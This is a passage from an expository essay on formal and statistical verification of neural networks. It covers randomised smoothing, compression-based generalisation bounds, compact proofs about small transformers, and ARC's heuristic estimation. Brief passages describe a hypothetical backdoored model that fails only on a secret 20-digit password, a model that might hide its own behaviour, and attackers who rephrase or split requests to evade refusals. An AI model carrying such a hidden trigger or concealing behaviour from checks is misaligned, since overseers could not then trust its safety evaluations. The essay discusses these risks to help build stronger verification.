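Much of the recent work tries to tighten the bounds. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two new families of linear bounds for the products inside attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) exactly optimises the softmax, the step that turns those products into weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses the size of the calculation instead, using methods invented for training large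 models across many chips.

Other work targets language models directly. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal certificates of fairness, motivated by the finding that swapping a word for a synonym can change a model's prediction. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores a connection between transformers and weighted automata, which are much simpler machines that move between states along transitions with numerical weights. None of this work comes close to a proof about how a model like Kimi K3 behaves on ordinary prompts.

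### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, a different kind of certificate, works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, drawing the noise for each colour value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any image classifier can then label the noisy copies, and the label with the most votes wins. The "smoothed" classifier outputs the label most likely to win such a vote.

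Let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and suppose p is above one half. Then no change to the photograph smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. R measures ordinary straight-line distance, treating the image as a long list of numbers. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

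The formula comes from the worst-case classifier. Of all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, the least stable is one that divides the space of images with a single flat boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the photograph. Moving the photograph onto that boundary puts half of the noisy copies on each side, which ties the vote. Any other classifier with the same p tolerates at least as large a change.

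For example, let σ be 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. We use a small first batch of noisy copies to pick a candidate label, say "stop sign", and then label 10,000 new ones. If 9,900 of these come out as "stop sign", we can say with 99.9 percent confidence that the true probability is at least about 0.9865. The radius is then

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9865) ≈ 0.5 × 2.21 ≈ 1.1.

A change of length 1.1 can take a single colour value from one extreme to the other. But the same change spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in a VGG-16 input image alters each by less than one step out of 255.

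The certificate can also be wrong. At 99.9 percent confidence, our bound on p has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too high for each photograph, so we should expect at most one invalid certificate per thousand certified photographs. Taking more samples enlarges the radius surprisingly little. If the model had labelled all 10,000 copies "stop sign", the radius would have been 1.6, and if it had done the same for 100,000 copies, the radius would have been only 1.9. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the added noise makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p tends to fall.

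This certificate is short, little more than a count of votes, and its length doesn't depend on the network. Checking it means repeating the sampling, which takes 10,000 runs of the network for one photograph. A network with a trillion parameters would need the same number of runs, but each would take far more computation.

But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. The original network may change its answer after a much smaller change to the image, and it may even get the unaltered photograph wrong. Keeping the guarantee in deployment means using the vote, which requires running the network many times for every answer. Language models raise a further problem, because there is no obvious way to add a little normally distributed noise to a word.

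### Stability is much less than good behaviour

Randomised smoothing and most of the competition's image benchmarks certify local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. Researchers like this property because they can specify it without defining what a stop sign looks like. The specification only compares the network's answer for one image with its answers for nearby images.

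That convenience makes the property weak. A classifier that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust, and a wrong label can be as stable as a right one. The certificate also covers only images very close to one photograph, so a picture of the same sign in the rain or from another angle needs its own certificate. The main ACAS Xu properties are much stronger. The network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a few inequalities can describe every situation with an aircraft directly ahead. Nobody knows how to describe every picture of a stop sign with inequalities on pixels.

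Enlarging the distance doesn't take us very far. At one of the points Katz and colleagues tested on an ACAS Xu network, proving robustness took six seconds for a distance of 0.01 and four hours for a distance of 0.1. They also formulated a global version, in which similar inputs must give similar outputs everywhere, but could prove it only for small networks. (For some very small transformers, researchers have proved bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs.)

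Developers can train networks to be provably robust, but this makes them less accurate. One image network in the 2026 competition classifies 84 percent of its test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66 percent as both correct and stable when each colour value may change by two steps out of 255. A network of the same kind, trained for changes of eight steps, classified only 57 percent correctly and was certifiably correct on 35 percent.

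Stability isn't always desirable with text, because a small change such as adding "not" to a sentence should often alter the answer. We would need to know which changes preserve the meaning, and the sentence classifiers in the competition show how hard this is to formalise. They recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each question, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

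α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these instances, but it is unclear what the answers mean for real users. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, in which case the proof doesn't cover it. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in practice. And the proofs concern only the small classifier, while the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

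We could try to approximate a claim like "this model never assists with a dangerous task" by proving that the model still refuses a particular dangerous request when we replace words with synonyms. If the request has 20 words and each has five synonyms, the proof has to cover 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, versions. Such a proof would be a real achievement, but Kimi K3's vocabulary allows about 10^104 texts of 20 tokens. An attacker can also rephrase the request completely, translate it, or split it into several questions that each look harmless.

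More proofs of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because the claim has no formal specification. Local robustness only compares a model's answers with each other, but this claim requires a definition of which answers help with a dangerous task, and that depends on what the user already knows and intends to do. We could train a second network to classify answers as dangerous and use its labels as the specification. A proof would then show that the first model never produces text that the second labels dangerous, but somebody would still have to find out which dangerous texts the second one misses.

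## Compression bounds on the error of large language models

Nobody has a formula for a dangerous answer, but people can label a model's answers and count how many are wrong. Statistical theorems can use that count to bound the model's error rate on cases nobody has labelled. Some of these bounds depend on the model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs that a model is highly complex, but the bounds require only a proof that it is simple, which any short program that prints the model provides.

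### The bound and its proof

Suppose we draw n examples independently from some distribution and measure how often a model gets them wrong. If we chose the model before drawing the examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of being misled by luck. The probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²).

We can't reliably estimate a model's error on new examples from its error on the examples we trained it on. Out of a million models that all guess at random, a few will do well on any sample, and training selects models that do well on it.

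We therefore need a guarantee that covers every model training might produce. Before seeing the data, we fix a prefix-free code, which gives each model its own string of bits such that no model's string is the beginning of another's. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the results begin with a particular string of C bits with probability 2^(−C). They can begin with at most one model's string, so the probabilities for all the models' strings add up to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many models.

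Let δ be the total risk of a wrong guarantee that we accept, say 5 percent. We allot a share δ × 2^(−C) of it to each model with a string of C bits. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The shares sum to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's true error exceeds its measured error by more than that model's t. This includes the model that training picks, regardless of how training picks it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the proof in about a page of its appendix.

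### When the bound is informative

For a strongly compressed model, we can take an example from Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They study safety judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing judge such as Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, and train only a small adaptor that modifies its weights. Their smallest adaptor for this judge consists of 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in all. Making the code prefix-free brings this to 91 bits. With 300,567 labelled examples and δ = 0.05,

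t = √((91 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 601,134) ≈ 0.010.

The judge's true error is therefore at most about one percentage point above its measured error. The eight billion original weights don't count towards C, provided that nobody used the examples to produce them. (With a public dataset, that can be hard to confirm.)

Suppose that training had changed all eight billion weights and we stored them in full, at 16 bits each. Then C would be 128 billion and t would be about 384. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is "vacuous", meaning that it rules nothing out. With about 2.9 bits of description per example, t reaches 1, and keeping it below 0.1 takes about 35 examples for every bit. For Kimi K3's 11 trillion bits, we would need almost four trillion independent examples before the bound excluded any error rate.

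Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat tighter bound than this one. On the same dataset, they certify that judges disagree with the labels at most 17 to 23 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Ordinary adaptors, with descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits, gave vacuous bounds, although their error rates on test data were 2 to 7 percentage points lower.

### From 124 million parameters to 70 billion

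Language models need a different measure of error, because there is often no single right next token. Researchers use the loss −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss. To cap the loss, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. The bound then holds with t multiplied by the width of the range of possible losses. They counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent.

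They trained a model with 124 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. To keep the model's description short, they restricted what training could change. The initial weights were random numbers that can be reproduced from a short seed. Training adjusted only a list of at most 200,000 numbers, which a fixed procedure expanded into changes to the weights. They rounded each number on the list to one of a few values.

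The resulting bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 4,500 tokens. This was the first informative bound for a language model, but the compressed model wrote mostly ungrammatical strings of words. A model trained in the normal way had a loss of 4.35 bits on new text, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from uniform guessing.

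Seven months later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents. It replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which lets each example depend on the ones before it. Azuma's inequality only requires that the difference between the actual and the expected loss on the next token, given the text so far, averages zero. The paper's larger dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, which leaves room for much longer descriptions of the model. Lotfi and colleagues could therefore take published LLaMA models, which write good text, and simply round the weights to two bits each.

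For the LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the bound was 4.28 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 19 tokens out of 32,000. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 6.14 bits, or about 70 tokens. (The paper's shorter table gives 6.39, apparently the figure for the chat version.) The larger model predicted the text better, but its bound was weaker because its description was ten times as long and the dataset was the same size.

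The token-level bound gives better numbers but guarantees less. It limits the average loss if the next token were redrawn after each context in the dataset, and doesn't cover new contexts, such as a user's prompt. Across four sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of this average loss closely tracked accuracy on other tasks, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

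*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The new bound's main term shrinks in proportion to C/n, rather than to the square root of C/n as in the earlier bound. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per weight, the paper estimates a gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) between the guaranteed and the measured loss. The guarantee is still loose, because the measured loss is only around 2 nats.

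Rounding can't shrink a model's description much below one bit per weight, and the number of weights keeps growing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes how to reproduce the training. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" model trained on real data picks which of them the student learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the random seed can rebuild the student from the list of picks. A pick takes few bits to record if the two models already agree, so the length of the list depends on what the student has learned, not on how many weights it has.

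For models of up to a billion parameters, this gives about one bit per parameter. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which is good evidence that a parameter count can greatly overstate a model's complexity. In the best case Qiu and colleagues report, the gap is 0.26 nats per token for a model with 247 million parameters. That model reads text one character at a time, so the figure isn't comparable with the estimate of 1.8.

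They calculate how long the list would be without producing it, because finding the picks would take far too long. The theorem only requires that a suitable code exists. But without the list, there is no compressed file to inspect, so an auditor who doubts the stated length has to repeat the training.

Other researchers bound how often a model gets a task right, which is closer to what users care about. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a large adaptor, then taught a tiny one to imitate it, and counted only the tiny one's bits in the bound. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and well above the original model's accuracy. Each of the four datasets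 had over 400,000 tasks with answers that a program could check, but few safety questions have comparable datasets.

### Why the proof can be short

At two bits per weight, the description of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes up about 17 gigabytes, but the proof of the bound fits on a page because it doesn't depend on a model's internals. The proof covers every model the code can describe, and applying the bound to one of them requires only the number of examples, the measured error and the length of the description.

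Most of the work lies in establishing those numbers. A checker has to decompress the model, confirm the file's length and run the model on the examples. (Lotfi and colleagues ran their model on a random subsample and added a small allowance for the extra uncertainty.) This work should count toward the size of any certificate, so the certificate here is large. But nobody has to understand the weights, and the work grows roughly in line with the model's size and the number of examples, whereas the number of cases in an exact proof can grow exponentially.

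The conclusion is also weaker than that of an exact proof, because it can be false even if every step is correct. At δ = 0.05, up to one sample in twenty may be unrepresentative enough to make the guarantee wrong. A checker cannot verify from the files that the examples are independent draws from the stated distribution, so the trusted base has to include the data collection process.

### What the bound leaves out

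The bound applies to the compressed model, and the original may behave differently. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a theorem that extends a bound on a simplified model to the original by adding the measured difference between their losses. That difference is representative only if it is measured on examples that played no part in producing either model, and anyone who has such examples could test the original directly. Deploying the compressed model itself is simpler. This is realistic at four bits per weight, as with Kimi K3, but not if the compressed model writes gibberish.

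The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the examples came from. Lamb and colleagues' certificates assume that the judge monitors one fixed model with a fixed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the same mix of user prompts. Deployed systems change often and users change what they ask, and a change in any of these conditions requires collecting new data and computing a new certificate.

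If we have fresh examples that nobody used to train or choose the model, we don't need compression, because the term C ln 2 drops out of the bound, as Zhu and colleagues note for data from a new source. With 300,567 fresh examples, t would be about 0.002 for a model of any size. An ordinary test on fresh data is therefore usually better for certifying a finished model. Compression bounds are more useful when labelled data is too scarce to set any aside, or when the aim is to explain why large models do well on new text.

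### Rare failures

Even an average error very close to zero may not be good enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we test it on n fresh, independent inputs. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a million, we need this chance to be at most 5 percent when p is exactly one in a million:

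(1 − 0.000001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million.

None of the three million trials can fail. If one does, we need about 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim. If we had also used the trials to train the model, the bound would again depend on the length of the model's description, and even the 91-bit adaptor would need about 66 million trials without a failure.

Running three million trials is practical when a program can recognise a failure, but it is much more work when an expert has to read every answer. The trials also have to be independent, which three million variations on a few hundred prompts are not. Even then, a model that answers a billion prompts a day could fail a thousand times a day without contradicting the result. Lowering the bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many trials.

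Attackers are a worse problem, because they don't draw their prompts from the test distribution. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless the prompt contains a particular password of 20 random digits. It would almost certainly pass three million random trials, or three trillion, and the claim about its average failure rate would be true. But anyone who knew the password could make it fail every time. To find or rule out such a failure, we would have to examine how the model computes its answers.

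## A small transformer: compact proofs compared with heuristic estimates

Researchers have worked out how a few very small networks compute their answers, and have used this to prove how accurate those networks are without running them on every input. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a network uses from its weights. If a trained network follows an algorithm, a proof can use the algorithm's structure, much as the seL4 proof uses the structure of the kernel's code. But even for these small networks, the guarantees get much weaker as the proofs get shorter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the first of these proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks and is trying to estimate their behaviour instead.

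### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, and its matrices hold 8,320 parameters. About half of these belong to the attention head, and nearly all the rest convert numbers to and from the network's internal format. On average, the networks answer correctly for 99.92 percent of the 16,777,216 (64^4) possible inputs.

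The aim was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. This property is much broader than the local robustness that most network verifiers prove, and it is easy to specify because the correct answer is by definition the largest of four numbers.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one network. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They devised 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of knowledge about how the networks work.

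The brute-force strategy runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, without using any such knowledge. This gives the exact accuracy but takes an estimated 2^47 (about 140 trillion) operations.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how one network operates and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 31, practically all the weight goes to 50. The head then raises each number's output score in proportion to its weight. Even if the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, 50 gets about 77 percent of the weight, so the network still answers 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path around the attention head, which carries information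 about the last number only.

The first shortcut works because the head's output is a weighted average. Suppose an input's largest number is 50, its last is 31, and the other two are 7 and 12. Gross and colleagues prove that the network answers this input correctly if it correctly answers every simpler input that keeps 50 and 31 but contains at most one of 7 and 12. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 64^3, or 262,144, of them. It also assumes the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3 percent.

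The cubic proof's advantage over trying every input would be even greater for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs to try, but according to its formula, the proof would need only about six times as much computation.

The other 100 strategies avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They look at two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. For example, any number far below the largest gets so little attention that the program can treat all such numbers as if they were the most harmful one. These are the main results:

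| Proof | Estimated operations | Operations per parameter | Certified accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 17 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 4,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 250 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff trick" | 2^21 (2 million) | 250 | 34.9% |

These proofs are compact only compared with brute force, since even the shortest in the table takes 250 operations for every parameter in the network. At that rate, a proof about Kimi K3 would need only about as much arithmetic as the model uses to write a few pages of text, though there is no reason to expect the rate to carry over to such a different network. The weakness of the guarantees is a bigger problem. The cubic proof can't rule out a wrong answer on almost 800,000 inputs, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

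The guarantees weaken because a short proof finds the worst case of each term separately. For example, let f = y and g = −y, where y lies between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0, but the smallest value of f is 0 and the smallest value of g is −63, so a program that minimizes them separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least −63. The "mean+diff trick" moves the part of g that depends on y into f before finding the worst cases. In the sub-cubic proof, this doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

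### Noise that a proof has to assume is harmful

The trick works because Gross and colleagues know how the two quantities are related, but nobody knows the corresponding relationships for much of what happens inside a network.

The attention scores in these networks form a 64-by-64 table, with one score for each pair of last number and attended number. Every row is almost the same steadily rising list, so a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, and what remains looks like noise.

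Replacing the table with the pattern causes only a small error. But to get the table, the program has to multiply several matrices, which a shorter proof should avoid. Gross and colleagues therefore tried simplifying the matrices before multiplying them. The proof then had to assume that the leftover noise in each matrix combined with the noise in the others in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

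Suppose, for example, that a simplified description of a layer leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of which is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are effectively random, the terms mostly cancel and their total is typically around 1 in size. A proof that can't establish anything about the signs has to allow for a total of 100, which is 100 times the typical size. If two more layers each multiply that ratio by 100, the proof has to allow for an error a million times larger than the typical one.

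Gross and colleagues found that better explanations help. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely. But they suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. In those cases, a proof would have to be long or give a weak guarantee, even if people understood everything in the network that looks like an algorithm.

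### Proofs as a test of explanations

A compact proof can also show whether an explanation of a network is good. Two teams had studied the same kind of network, which learns the multiplication table of a finite group, and proposed different algorithms for what it does. One such group is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where "multiplying" two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed, proposed a third explanation based on it, and turned all three explanations into proofs.

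Their program takes an explanation as an extra input but never trusts it. A false explanation may lead to a useless bound, but never to one above the network's true accuracy. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, and the program ran three times faster than brute force. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs a promising approach. (Jaburi worked on both papers.)

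A threefold saving on 14,400 possible inputs is modest, and people had to write each of these proofs for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method for automating this step by turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper tries the method on language models that write simple stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters.

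For the whole model, the resulting bounds are vacuous. The proof works through the layers in order, and its error bound after each layer is

K × (the bound after the previous layer) + (the new error),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3, an error in one layer can count 3^10, or about 59,000, times over after ten more layers, even if real errors hardly grow.

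Much of the new error in each layer comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof counts all but the strongest feature at each neuron as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserves about 10 percent of what a layer contributes to the model's performance. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's activity in one feature raised this to about 60 percent. The improvement gives a useful bound within a single layer, but nobody has yet made the errors small enough to give a useful bound for the whole model.

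### Estimating instead of proving

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this failure to the difficulty of proving a lack of structure. For example, mathematicians are confident that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because they see no reason for any other proportion, but turning that lack of a reason into a proof is extremely hard. In the extreme case, Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs that a string is highly complex.

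ARC proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this the presumption of independence in a 2022 paper. A heuristic explanation describes the structure that people or programs have found in a network, treats everything else as unrelated, and gives a best guess about the network's behaviour. If someone later finds more structure, the guess may change. In the earlier example, the best guess is that the 10,000 small terms nearly cancel, because nobody has given a reason for their signs to match.

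Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote an estimator for the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs. The true accuracy is known only because these networks are small enough to run on every input.

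Heuristic explanations need some standard of quality, because one could otherwise explain any behaviour by listing enough special facts. ARC's standard is called surprise accounting. It adds up two quantities, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and looks random, but outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up "true", so the total is 256 bits. Now suppose we notice that the circuit's last step is an OR, which is true for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and the total falls to

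1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so the last step is always "A or not A". Describing this pattern gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

That full explanation is also a proof, but the partial one that mentions only the OR is not. Surprise accounting measures both on the same scale. Its first term corresponds to the length of a proof and its second to the looseness of the proof's bound. We can also use it to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, we have no reason to expect anything hidden.

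### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC wants to use such explanations to estimate the chance of rare catastrophes, which ordinary testing can't do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* imagines a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18).

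Observing even one such catastrophe in random tests would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in all. (That gives only a rough figure, since each condition would occur about once. Getting each probability to within about 10 percent would take a hundred times as many runs.)

The estimate depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that one time in a thousand when the first condition holds, a common cause makes the other two hold as well. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least 10^(−9), a billion times higher than the estimate. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, because all three conditions would so rarely hold in the same run. The estimator needs an explanation that includes the common cause.

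ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always exists. If we estimate a network's average output from N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, does at least as well in the same computing time by reasoning from the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the network's parameters, or a fixed multiple of that length.

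The estimator may run the network on some inputs, but it may not extrapolate from them to others. Suppose its explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. The estimator has to count those hundred as 1 and all the others as 0, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect more ones. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to answer questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

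ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object that may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, so an explanation of Kimi K3 could take up a terabyte or more. ARC hopes that an algorithm can build the explanation while the model trains, with about as much compute as the training itself.

### Is there always a reason?

The matching sampling principle isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of reasoning from structure. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore states a related conjecture formally. The conjecture is based on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

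The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into another string of the same length without ever losing information. Take a circuit for strings of 3n bits, and suppose that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of none at all is about

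e^(−1,024) ≈ 10^(−445).

A circuit with this property should therefore have some structure that accounts for it. ARC conjectures that an efficient checker exists that accepts at least one polynomial-length explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits.

The checker is allowed to accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property, as long as it rarely does so for random circuits. If it were never allowed to do so, accepted explanations would be proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts reject. ARC's conjecture is weaker than a claim that short proofs exist, and it might be true. ARC thinks it is probably impossible to prove even if it is true, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

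In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prepare a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They look for random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so that a striking pattern in the outputs would be a real coincidence. Very wide networks behave this way if the function applied by each unit averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition once a constant of about 0.4 is subtracted from it. In their view, the conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

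### Networks with random weights

ARC has shown that reasoning from structure can beat sampling, but for networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a network with random weights and estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs without running it once. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network without attention heads.)

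The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit follows the standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which we can calculate without sampling. Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, so in a wide network its input is again close to normal. The method tracks the averages, how the units vary together, and the most important departures from the normal distribution. Tracking more of these departures gives a better estimate in wide networks but takes more computation.

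Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width, provided the number of layers is fixed and the accuracy target is demanding enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 330,000 weights, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The program is unoptimised and often takes longer to run than sampling.

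The results for rare events matter more for safety. In one test, the event was that a value in the last layer exceeded 3. Sampling with 5,695 random runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With similar compute, the new method had a typical error of under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, at about 1 in 570,000.

All of this depends on random weights. Training can make complicated relationships between units important, and the method would ignore them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to find a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output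 weights, but it hadn't fully solved even that case.

### What an estimate can miss

Both approaches use the model's weights, so either could in principle account for the model from the previous section that fails only when a prompt contains a secret 20-digit password. A sound proof system would never certify that this model is always safe, and a good heuristic estimate would put its failure rate slightly above zero.

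If nobody noticed the part of the network that checks for the password, a compact proof would have to assume the worst about it, so the guarantee would be weaker but still true. A heuristic estimate would assume that no such part exists, and could be wrong by any factor with no sign of the error. This is a serious disadvantage of heuristic estimates if the model's developer, or the model itself, may have hidden something.

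ARC also does not require its estimator to check the explanation it receives. In the group-operation work, a false explanation could only weaken the bound, but here it could make a dangerous model look safe. ARC defends this choice by arguing that the algorithm that produces the explanation has access to the whole training process, and that the estimates would be accurate on average over the randomness in training. The trusted base would therefore have to include that algorithm and the training record. A version with checkable explanations would have to multiply the estimator's allowed running time by about the number of parameters, which ARC doubts is practical. For Kimi K3, the factor would be in the trillions.

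We can test estimates only where sampling works. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could confirm their figures for rare events because they had run each network on 17 billion inputs. Nobody could check a probability estimate of 10^(−18) for a large model this way, so any trust in it would have to rest on the method's success with more frequent events.

For large models, though, nobody has a proof method that gives a useful bound on overall behaviour. An estimate that is usually right would be much better than a proven bound that rules nothing out, such as a failure rate of at most 100 percent. Such an estimate would also help developers decide which failures to look for, even if it couldn't support a claim that there are none.

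### Finding explanations for large models

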